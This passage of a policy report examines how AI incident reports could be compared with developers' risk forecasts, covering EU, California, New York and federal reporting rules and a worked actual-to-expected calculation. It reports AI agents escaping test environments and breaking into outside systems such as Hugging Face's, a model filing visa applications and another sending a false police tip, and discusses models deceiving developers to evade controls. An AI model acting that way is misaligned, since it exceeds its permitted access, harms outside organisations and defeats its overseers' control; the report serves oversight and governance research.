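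The estimate will instead be too high if one source covers mainly English-language news and the other mainly Chinese-language news, because few cases will be on both lists. Poor matching has the same effect. If analysts fail to recognise three of the 12 shared cases because the lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 200 to 267.

No version of the method can count cases that neither source could have found. A better pair might be a developer's records of banned accounts and a bank's records of fraud complaints, since they detect fraud in different ways. The two organisations would still need a lawful way to match cases without exposing customers' data. With three or more sources, statisticians can also model some of the dependence between them.

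### What drug and vehicle safety records show

Regulators have collected reports of suspected drug side effects since the 1960s, and researchers have measured how many side effects go unreported. They search patients' records or follow patients closely, then check which of the reactions they find were reported. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 such studies and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%.

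If 94% of reactions go unreported, 100 reports would represent about 1,670 reactions. But in the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, so the true number could be anywhere from about 560 to 5,000. Regulators therefore can't multiply reports by a standard factor, and AI researchers don't yet have comparable studies from which to estimate one.

Drug regulators can still spot possible side effects without knowing how many people take a drug. Suppose 3% of all reports about one drug mention liver failure, compared with 1% of reports about other drugs. The ratio of 3 is a reason to investigate. If doctors fail to report the same share of every kind of reaction, the missing reports don't change this ratio. Analysts could similarly check whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of one chatbot model's incidents. However, a widely reported lawsuit about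 self-harm could encourage similar reports about that model and create a false signal.

Automated vehicles are a better model for calculating rates because companies can measure how far their cars drive. Since 2021, the American road safety regulator has required companies to report certain crashes. Its published counts do not include miles driven, but the robotaxi company Waymo publishes its own mileage.

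Researchers at Waymo used these figures in a study of 7.1 million miles driven without a human driver (Kusano and colleagues, 2024). They found about 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 2.8 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about four crashes where human drivers would have had about 20, an A/E of 0.2. The 95% interval is about 0.05 to 0.5, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference, even with so few crashes.

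The regulator estimates that police never hear about 32% of injury crashes and 60% of crashes that only damage property. So comparing police records of human drivers with everything a robotaxi company reports would make the robotaxis look worse than they are.

The AI Incident Database's May to July batch also includes at least six Waymo incidents. In one, a flood swept a car into a waterway, and in another, a car reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. These accounts can help engineers find problems that a crash rate would miss, but without the number of miles driven, they don't show whether robotaxis are becoming safer.

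AI developers have the equivalent figures for conversations and agent tasks, but outsiders mostly don't.

### Why monitoring after release is difficult

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also known as AI 800-4, examines the practical obstacles. It draws on 87 papers and three 2025 workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The review collects experts' views and does not measure how many incidents go unrecorded, but it helps explain why a reliable count is so hard to produce.

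The participants complained that there were no trusted standards for what to measure or how. Each incident database uses its own criteria, and some people did not know whether to report a model's bad behaviour through the same channels as an ordinary security flaw. One participant said that efforts to monitor incidents were "so dependent on news coverage". As of July 2025, there was still no consensus even on what an AI "incident" is, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025).

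Information is also scattered among companies. A developer may not know what a business customer uses its model for, and the customer can't see how the model works. Employees sometimes use AI through personal accounts, so their employer has no complete record. Activity logs would help, but they may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent. Publishing only broad summaries protects users better but can leave out the details needed to recognise an incident.

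Rao and colleagues also found that competition, cost and a shortage of qualified staff discourage monitoring. Frequent product changes make monitoring harder, because a method that works for one version may not suit the next. These obstacles make it harder to measure exposure as well as incidents, because a company that doesn't know which of its products use a model can't count the tasks that model performed.

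Companies also have a legal reason to keep quiet about harm, since a detailed record of it could become evidence against them in court (McGregor, 2026, *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*). McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, had hoped that companies and governments would share their own records, but after eight years this has largely not happened. Many companies do keep user complaints and bug reports, which contain some of the same information but aren't labelled as incidents.

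He recommends that governments begin with AI security incidents because they already have systems for sharing information about software vulnerabilities, and companies are less likely to resist. This is probably the most practical place to start. But the NCSC's report shows that investigators may struggle to identify the model involved in a security incident, so a government would need to collect that information wherever it exists.

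## What incidents must developers report, and do the reports allow a comparison?

As of December 2026, developers of the most capable AI models must report some serious incidents to authorities in the EU and California. New York and Illinois will require reports starting in January 2027, but no US federal law clearly requires them. None of these rules requires developers to report exposure, so incident reports alone aren't enough to calculate an actual-to-expected ratio (A/E).

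| Regime | Who must report | Deadline | Who receives the report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | Developers of models with "systemic risk" | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| EU, high-risk systems | Companies that supply AI for certain sensitive uses | 2 to 15 days | The national market surveillance authority | Probably little effect before December 2027 |
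| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable authority such as the police in urgent cases | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours | The state | From January 2027 |
| US federal government | Nobody, under any general AI law | None | None | No law in force |

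### The EU's two duties

The EU AI Act has separate incident-reporting duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk and for high-risk systems, which include AI used in hiring and credit scoring. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Under Article 55, developers of models with systemic risk must track, document and report serious incidents and possible ways to correct them, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a guide by the law firm act legal.

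Under the Act, an incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of these outcomes:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

DLA Piper (2025), another law firm, notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined, which companies have criticised.

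The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, is more specific. After learning that their model was involved, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. They should name the model, give the incident's start and end dates, describe the harm and explain the cause, including any safeguards that failed. They must update the report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

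Under Article 73 of the Act, suppliers of high-risk systems must report an incident to the authority of the country where it happened, by a deadline that depends on the harm, according to the compliance firm Standard Intelligence. This duty was originally due to take effect in August 2026, but lawmakers have postponed the main rules on high-risk systems. For example, some organisations that use these systems must assess the effects on people's rights, but that duty now starts on 2 December 2027, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The reporting duty probably has little practical effect until the rules that define a high-risk system apply too.

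The European Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), the guidance lists the purposes of reporting as early warning, accountability, prompt corrective measures and public trust. Checking earlier risk estimates is not on the list, which may help explain why the rules do not require the data needed for such checks.

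### California's four triggers

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the first American state law of this kind. It is partly meant to produce evidence for later laws, as Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, explains with twelve co-authors. Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
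2. A catastrophic risk becomes reality and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with weapons such as biological ones, by committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or by evading control. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The fourth trigger is therefore the only one that can apply when nobody has been harmed.

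The state's form has to cover only the date of the incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer that learns more later may file an amended report but does not have to. The duty to report applies to all developers of frontier models, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million face fines, which can reach $1 million per violation.

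Developers and members of the public submit reports confidentially through a portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. State officials may pass the reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the public cannot obtain them under California's records law. Each year, Cal OES must produce an anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

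SB 53 also requires risk estimates. Large developers must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. The office should therefore have both estimates and incident reports for the same company, but the law does not require anyone to compare them.

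Some of the estimates may also be missing. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in September that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. An honest, precise forecast with a sound basis should therefore not violate this law, even if it proves wrong.

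### New York and Illinois

New York amended its RAISE Act to follow California's law closely, and Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both take effect at the beginning of 2027 and use essentially the same definition of an incident as California. The main difference is the 72-hour deadline, which in New York runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred. New York is also setting up an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services that will publish annual reports.

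A shorter deadline gets information to officials sooner, but a company knows less after three days than after 15, so its first report will probably need more correction. This gives a regulator that wants an accurate record more reason to require updates.

### The US federal position

Federal law covers some AI incidents through rules written for other purposes. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. Healthcare and financial companies must report some leaks of personal data. But a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may not have to tell anyone if there was no data breach, consumer harm or effect on investors.

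The White House has begun to demand more from developers. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the administration's Super Intelligence Force then said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for advanced AI. A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a reporting process.

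The next day, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. One of the practices is called "Notify Government". The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures.

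This definition is much broader than California's because nobody has to be hurt. Hoefer adds that it applies even if the incident affects nobody outside the company. The practices also cover near misses, defined as events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. But if someone tricks a model into misbehaving, the practices count that person's action as the primary cause, so they would provide little evidence about misuse.

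Congress has not yet made any of this a general duty. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly required companies to report agents breaking out of their test environments. In early December, Leiserson gave evidence on AI-enabled cyber incidents to two House subcommittees and called for leadership from Congress (*Upheaval, Action, Leadership*, 2026).

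### The test case: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's live systems. The reporting regimes treated the case very differently.

**California.** Officials said the incident did not meet the state's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Their conclusion is easy to understand for the first three triggers, since no injuries were known and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion.

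The fourth trigger is harder to rule out. The models got past OpenAI's controls, and the test was meant to measure hacking, not attempts to deceive OpenAI. However, a model can get past controls without deceiving its developer, and the law also requires evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law doesn't explain how to judge whether the risk is materially higher, so two officials with the same facts could reach different conclusions.

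State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said it was a mistake to settle for the narrower law after Governor Newsom vetoed his earlier bill, SB 1047. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it is unclear whether it had to. Fischer and Presta point out that the attack arguably caused none of the four kinds of harm in the AI Act's definition of a serious incident. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be.

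Under the Act's wording, developers might not have to report a similar incident, for at least two reasons. First, whether an incident meets the definition depends on its consequences. Suppose an agent breaks into two companies in the same way, but copies customers' personal data from one and finds nothing sensitive at the other. Only the first break-in is likely to meet the definition, because copying the data may breach the customers' fundamental rights. According to Fischer and Presta, most of the reported attacks by AI agents did not expose personal data.

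The second concerns unreleased models. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. Excluding them would leave a major gap, since all four serious incidents that Anthropic found in its own records happened during testing.

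Even when a company reports an incident, the regulator may learn too little. The AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews' reporting. Uuk explains that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and safety practices in response. From a routine comparison of risk estimates with incidents, the Commission would learn the number of incidents and the companies' changes without a special investigation.

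A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI did not file a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). A count of formal EU reports would therefore include the Hugging Face attack but not RubyGems.

Under the federal practices, the Hugging Face attack would almost certainly count as a control incident, because the models went beyond their assigned test and got past the controls meant to contain them. But the practices are voluntary, and the agencies published them three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

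### What the reports leave out

The table shows which data each regime collects in its incident reports. New York's law is similar enough to California's to share a column.

| Data needed for a comparison | EU, under the Code of Practice | California and New York | US federal practices (voluntary) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | The model involved | **Empty** | No required field |
| Date of the event | Start and end dates | Yes | No required field |
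| Date of discovery | **Empty** | **Empty** | No required field |
| Exposure | **Empty** | **Empty** | No required field |
| Severity | Harm and who suffered it | Only as part of the description | No required field |
| Safeguards active | Those that failed or that someone bypassed | **Empty** | Analysis of the causes |
| Earlier risk estimate | **Empty** | **Empty** | No required field |
| Later corrections | Required | Optional in California | After-action reports |
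| Near misses | Only patterns linked to a serious incident | **Empty** | Included |

A developer may volunteer more, for example by naming the model in its description of the incident. But a regulator can't rely on data that only some companies provide.

The most important omission is **exposure**, such as the number of tasks the agents performed. If a developer forecasts one control incident per 100 million agent tasks and then reports three, the ratio of actual to expected incidents (A/E) is 1 if its agents performed 300 million tasks but 5 if they performed 60 million.

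Incident reports do not include the earlier risk estimate, but regulators may have it from other documents. California receives summaries of risk assessments, and developers that follow the EU's Code send the AI Office a separate report on each model's risks. Someone would still have to match each incident to the right estimate, which is difficult without the model version. An incident might also involve a kind of harm that the estimate did not cover.

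**The date of discovery** is needed to estimate how many incidents are still unknown. Regulators can work it out roughly from the date of the report, because a developer in California that meets the normal deadline reports an incident within 15 days of discovering it. But they can't tell whether a developer met the deadline without knowing the date of discovery.

The deadlines also do not speed up discovery. Anthropic found its January 2026 incident in August. If California's law had covered the incident, a report within 15 days of discovery would have been on time, more than six months after the event. In another case, a Claude model sent a false tip to Philadelphia's police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October, so most of the delay came before discovery.

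Fischer and Presta report a different kind of delay in OpenAI's breach of an Australian Medicare statistics portal, where OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the government. The dates of the event and the report are not enough to distinguish late discovery from late reporting. Better monitoring would help with the first, and a reporting deadline with the second.

Fischer and Presta found that no breakout so far had clearly met the reporting thresholds in the state laws. California's first annual summary could therefore list no critical safety incidents, even though agents from several companies attacked real organisations during the period it covers. That would not show that developers' low estimates were right, because a catastrophe would be unlikely in any one year even if the risk were many times higher than they estimated.

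The summary will also be anonymous and combine data from different companies, so outsiders could not use it to check one developer's forecast even if there were many incidents. They could not easily combine the summary with EU records either, because they would not know which incidents appeared in both.

Reports under these regimes leave out almost all common forms of misuse. Few individual frauds, for example, would reach the EU's or the states' thresholds, so a developer that forecasts how often criminals will use its model for fraud would still rely mainly on its own monitoring.

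### GovAI's recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara from September 2026, notes that the public learned of the recent incidents from companies, victims, independent researchers and government evaluators, even though several places already had reporting rules. It recommends that policymakers:

1. require developers to report near misses
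2. include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use
3. require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. make it easier to establish which agent was responsible for an action
5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. test "safe harbour" arrangements, which give companies some legal protection if they report early and candidly
7. require developers to plan how they will fix failures, check that they have done so, and ensure that other companies learn the lessons.

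The first two would increase the number of recorded events the most. Near misses are more common than disasters, so they can reveal errors in an estimate sooner. Including tests would add cases like the Hugging Face attack, regardless of how much damage they caused. Better attribution would help with attacks in which investigators can identify the software but not the model behind it.

None of the seven specifically requires developers to report exposure or their earlier estimates. Regulators could use the fifth to require developers to keep records of both. Without them, wider reporting would lengthen the list of failures but still not provide a failure rate. The list would help prevent repeat failures, which is GovAI's main aim.

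### The case against wider duties

The most practical objection is that regulators could receive far more reports than they can read. When OpenAI simulated coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, it found about 63 severe flags per 100,000 tasks. At that rate, a company whose agents performed a million similar tasks a day would have about 230,000 flags a year. Some would be false alarms, and many would not qualify as near misses. But if only 1% had to be reported, that one company would still file 2,300 reports a year. By comparison, the US nuclear regulator's precursor programme covered 165 event reports in its 2024 review.

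Ziosi and her co-authors therefore treat how to sort incident information as one of the main choices California has to make. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), from the developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, similarly calls for timely notice of "actionable information to the right sets of actors". Most minor events would not need an individual report, though. A regular total would usually be enough to compare forecasts with results.

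Cost is a stronger objection for small companies than for the largest developers, which already monitor their models. The law firm Latham & Watkins describes the Commission's draft template for high-risk systems as extensive and advises companies to keep their documentation up to date because the deadlines are short. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. When the definitions are vague, companies must also either pay lawyers to decide whether each event qualifies or report everything to be safe.

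Overlapping rules add to the work of reporting. After a serious cyberattack by its model, a developer might have five days to report to the EU, 15 to California and three to New York. SB 53 partly addresses this by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule instead. But that rule would not have to require reports to California, so accepting it could save companies work while leaving the state without its own record of incidents.

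Legal liability may do more to discourage candour. Hoefer points out that a good report shows what engineers knew and when, which could help someone suing the company. According to act legal, the Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. California keeps reports out of public records. These protections make reporting less risky, but a court may still be able to order a company to hand over its own documents.

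A safe harbour would offer more protection, but an overly generous one could shield a company that ignored obvious dangers. Policymakers could limit it to the contents of the report, so victims could still sue using other evidence.

They could also separate learning from punishment. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, distinguishes those run by regulators from those run by other government agencies. In American aviation, for example, pilots can report near misses to NASA, which has no power to punish them. A voluntary system like this is good at revealing new problems, but it can't reliably show how often they occur because nobody knows how many people choose not to report.

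Security is a good reason to keep some details secret, since a full account of how an agent escaped could help attackers or reveal weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. California's legislature gave similar reasons for exempting incident reports from public records, and told officials to consider security and trade secrets before passing reports on. These concerns justify withholding technical details more than totals. An attacker would learn very little from the number of incidents per million tasks, although some developers may regard the number of tasks as a trade secret.

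## How could developers and regulators make the comparison routine?

General risk management already includes checking estimates against outcomes. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that the international risk assessment standard IEC 31010 stresses comparing predicted outcomes with actual ones. AI developers have been slower to adopt this practice. For example, Google DeepMind promised to update its list of risks and capability thresholds at least once a year, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found no description of how a risk discovered after release would lead to new analysis.

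A developer could make the comparison for every new model in seven steps. AI researchers have tried or proposed some of them. The others are inferences from actuarial practice, and developers would need to test whether they work for AI.

| Step | What the developer does | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lodges a dated forecast before release | AI research |
| 2 | Fixes the definition of each event and the grader that will count it | AI research |
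| 3 | Records exposure by product and type of task | Actuarial practice |
| 4 | Counts known incidents 30, 90 and 365 days after release | Actuarial practice |
| 5 | Calculates the actual-to-expected ratio (A/E) and its interval, allowing for incidents not yet known | Actuarial practice |
| 6 | Explains the gap between forecast and outcome | Both |
| 7 | Publishes each revision and keeps the old figures visible | Actuarial practice |

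### The forecast record

A regulator or public registry should hold the forecast so that the developer can't change it later. A developer that considers its expected number of customers a trade secret could lodge a sealed copy and open it when it publishes the first results. These are the minimum fields, filled in for a fictional AI agent called Agent 4:

| Field | Invented entry | Basis |
|---|---|---|
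| Date lodged | 2 January, the day before release | AI research |
| Model and system version | Agent 4.0 with its standard tools | AI research |
| Event | The agent deletes or shares a customer's files without permission | AI research |
| Period of use | The first 30 days after release | AI research |
| Expected exposure | 30 million tasks, of which 80% are coding and 20% web browsing | Actuarial practice |
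| Forecast rate | 2 per million tasks (1 for coding, 6 for browsing) | AI research |
| Safeguards assumed | The agent asks before deleting or sending files | Actuarial practice |
| Way of counting | Grader version 7 and customer complaints, with human review of both | AI research |
| Share of incidents known at each age | 30% after 30 days, 60% after 90, 95% after 365 | Actuarial practice |
| Reasons for the forecast | Simulated tasks and the record of Agent 3 | AI research |

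A developer that can't simulate deployment could base its risk estimate on its safety tests. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. After release, the developer could count these failures to see how far off the estimate was.

Developers could narrow the definition of an event to improve their results. Suppose reviewers find 80 cases of deleted files, and the developer then decides that 35 don't count because the users had given the agent broad permissions. The A/E falls by 44% although the agent's behaviour hasn't changed. Fixing the definition in advance helps, but some cases will always be borderline. The developer should therefore publish how many cases it rejected and let an outside reviewer check a random sample of them. If the reviewer finds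 no real incidents in a sample of 300, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1% on the share of cases that were wrongly rejected.

A developer might also choose a very narrow definition from the start, which a regulator could prevent by requiring forecasts for a standard list of events. Developers should also publish the number of serious incidents that no forecast covered, since many risks become apparent only after release, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Williams and colleagues run a similar check in their audit after release.

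### The incident record

Each incident record must contain enough information to match the incident to a forecast. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the body receiving reports give each incident a number, so that later reports can refer to it. Reporters would mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and each answer as known, estimated or unknown. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) proposes recording the exact model and system version and details of the tools the agent used.

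| Minimum field | Why the comparison needs it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Incident number | Links later reports to the first one | AI research |
| Number of the underlying fault | Shows which incidents share a cause | Actuarial practice |
| Exact model and system version | Matches the incident to the right forecast | AI research |
| Dates of start, end, discovery and report | Show how long incidents remain unknown | AI research |
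| How the developer found out | Helps separate better detection from more incidents | Actuarial practice |
| Product and type of task | Matches the incident to its exposure | Actuarial practice |
| Harm so far, or "near miss" | Allows separate counts by severity | AI research |
| Tools, permissions and safeguards | Shows whether the forecast's assumptions held | AI research |
| Forecast it counts against, or "none" | Reveals events that nobody forecast | Actuarial practice |
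| Certainty of each answer | Separates facts from early guesses | AI research |
| Stage and earlier versions of the report | Shows how the assessment changed | AI research |

The dates in incident reports need clear definitions. Sidhu and colleagues note that the European Commission's reporting template distinguishes an incident's start, end and detection, although the EU's Code of Practice does not itself call for the date of detection. The template does not define these terms, so the "end" could be the day the developer fixed the system or the day the harm stopped.

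Whether a repeated failure counts as one incident or many is still unsettled, so forecasters must state whether they are predicting incidents or underlying faults.

The developer should also count incidents that its automated grader did not find. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of the faults. The developer should keep a count that includes such reports separate from one based only on automated flags.

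Privacy is a harder problem, because a developer that deletes conversations quickly can't search them months later. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies normally stored nothing.

Most of the comparison doesn't require keeping old conversations. A developer could run its grader on conversations before deleting them and keep only the date, model version, type of task and result. It could keep transcripts of suspected incidents for longer and, with users' consent, a small random sample of the rest. Ezell and colleagues also suggest longer storage for riskier uses, such as agents that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

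If a developer deletes conversations after 60 days, it can't search them for earlier cases of a kind of misbehaviour it learns about later. The number of known cases may then stop growing because the evidence is gone, which could look as if the developer had found them all. The developer should publish how long it keeps its logs and what share of its exposure it can still search.

Sidhu and colleagues warn that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from anonymised data. Public reports should therefore contain totals, and only authorised reviewers should see individual records.

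### A worked example

Suppose Agent 4 performs 30 million tasks in its first 30 days, as expected. After 90 days, the developer calculates its A/E. All figures in this example are invented.

1. The forecast was 2 incidents per million tasks, which gives 2 × 30 = 60 expected incidents.
2. The developer knows of 45 incidents from these tasks. Dividing 45 by 60 gives 0.75, so the agent looks safer than forecast.
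3. With earlier models, only 60% of the eventual total was known after 90 days. The developer should therefore have expected to know of 0.60 × 60 = 36 incidents by now.
4. The correct A/E is 45/36 = 1.25.
5. A count of 45 is consistent with a true expected number between about 32.8 and 60.2, at 95% confidence. Dividing both limits by 36 gives an interval for the A/E of about 0.91 to 1.67.

The forecast now looks too low, although chance could still explain the difference. Dividing the 45 known incidents by 0.60 gives an estimated eventual total of 75, including 30 that are still unknown. This is the chain-ladder method that insurers use for late claims.

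The developer repeats the calculation at each age:

| Days after release | Known incidents | Expected by then | Known incidents ÷ 60 | A/E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 18 | 0.33 | 1.11 | 0.68–1.72 |
| 90 | 45 | 36 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 0.91–1.67 |
| 365 | 74 | 57 | 1.23 | 1.30 | 1.02–1.63 |

Only the last interval excludes 1, and it barely does. Checking the data three times also makes a false alarm more likely than checking once.

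The intervals don't account for uncertainty about how quickly the developer finds incidents, or for incidents that share a cause. If monitoring has improved and the developer now finds 75% of incidents within 90 days, it should have expected 45 by then, and the ratio of actual to expected incidents (A/E) at 90 days would be exactly 1. If it finds only 50% in that time, the A/E would be 1.5. If the 45 actual incidents came from 15 faults that each caused three, the 90-day interval would widen to about 0.70 to 2.06.

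By the time the 365-day count is ready, the developer may have replaced Agent 4 several times. It can still finish the count because the 30 million tasks have already happened, so the exposure is fixed and only the number of incidents they caused remains to be established. The result comes too late for most decisions about Agent 4, but it helps grade the developer's forecasting and provides the development pattern for later models. If a model is in use for only a few weeks and has too few incidents to analyse alone, the developer could combine its data with data from closely related versions.

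### Explaining the gap

A change in the mix of tasks can account for much of an A/E of 1.30, even if the agent was little more dangerous than expected on each type of task. Suppose the developer finds from its exposure records that browsing made up 30% of tasks instead of 20%, with 21 million coding tasks and 9 million browsing tasks. At the forecast rates of 1 incident per million coding tasks and 6 per million browsing tasks, it should have expected 21 × 1 + 9 × 6 = 75 incidents. It should have known of 95% of these, or about 71, after a year. The 74 known incidents then give an A/E of 1.04.

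The agent behaved almost exactly as forecast on each type of task, but the developer misjudged how people would use it. Both ratios are worth publishing, because the first shows how accurate the whole forecast was and the second, 1.04, shows how accurate the forecast of the agent's behaviour was. For its next model, the developer should expect more browsing and leave the two rates roughly as they are.

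OpenAI's researchers separated errors in a similar way when they reran their simulation with messages from the new model's own users. A developer could also check whether safeguards were switched off, whether it counted exposure correctly and whether reviewers had become stricter. If none of these explains the gap, the developer probably needs to change the forecast rates.

The published record should show all three A/Es with their dates and the reason for each revision. The developer could also commit to revisiting its risk analysis whenever an interval excludes 1 or a serious incident fits no forecast. This would link experience to analysis, which Google DeepMind's policy did not do.

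### Testing predictions before release

Regulators may need to decide whether to trust a developer before any incident data exist. Chan (2024) proposes having a developer predict its model's results on new tests that it cannot run, which would give regulators some evidence. The developer's staff would make the predictions in a monitored environment. If the predictions were poor, the regulator would give less weight to the developer's claims about safety. It could also require closer monitoring after release, ask for more tests or block the release, depending on how much harm the model could do.

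It is hard to set a pass mark for a developer's predictions. If a model fails 90% of the tests, someone who always predicts failure will be right 90% of the time without understanding the model. Chan suggests comparing the developer with a control group who know only basic facts, such as the model's size and the computing power used to train it. A developer that does worse than this group probably doesn't understand its model well. The regulator could also limit the time and computing power available for the predictions, but limits that are too strict would make even a well-understood model impossible to predict.

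Credibility theory suggests a way to weight a developer's claims, though the proposal doesn't include a formula for this. Suppose a developer forecasts 2 incidents per million tasks, while similar products from other companies have had 5. A regulator that gave the developer's forecast a weight of 0.8 would plan for 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6 per million. With a weight of 0.3, it would plan for 4.1. These weights are invented, and a regulator would need results from many forecasts to choose them well.

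Developers might also pad their forecasts. If the public sees any A/E below 1 as a success, a developer that privately expects 60 incidents has a reason to forecast 120. Chan's proposal has the same problem if regulators punish underestimates more heavily than overestimates. He suggests judging the reasoning behind each prediction and penalising developers that consistently overestimate.

A proper scoring rule would also discourage padding forecasts. Under the logarithmic score, a developer that expects 60 incidents would raise its expected penalty by about 18 points if it forecast 120, and by about 12 if it forecast 30. Regulators should therefore publish this score alongside the A/E ratio and not treat a low ratio as a success in itself.

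Developers could start trying the method internally, as Chan recommends, and regulators could rely more on real A/Es as they accumulate.

### The Basel traffic lights

Bank regulators already attach financial consequences to inaccurate risk forecasts. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) established this approach for banks that use their own models to estimate how much they could lose on trading.

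Each day, a bank states its value-at-risk, the loss it expects to exceed on only 1% of trading days. Regulators multiply such estimates to help determine how much capital the bank must have to absorb losses, so banks have an incentive to underestimate their value-at-risk.

To check the estimates, regulators count the days on which the loss exceeded the stated amount. These days are called exceptions. Over 250 trading days, about a year, an accurate model should have 2.5 exceptions on average. The number of exceptions puts the bank in a green, yellow or red zone and determines the multiplier. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Internal models approach*, the current standard, keeps the same bands but calls the middle one amber:

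| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Multiplier in 1996 | Current multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | Green | 3.00 | 1.50 |
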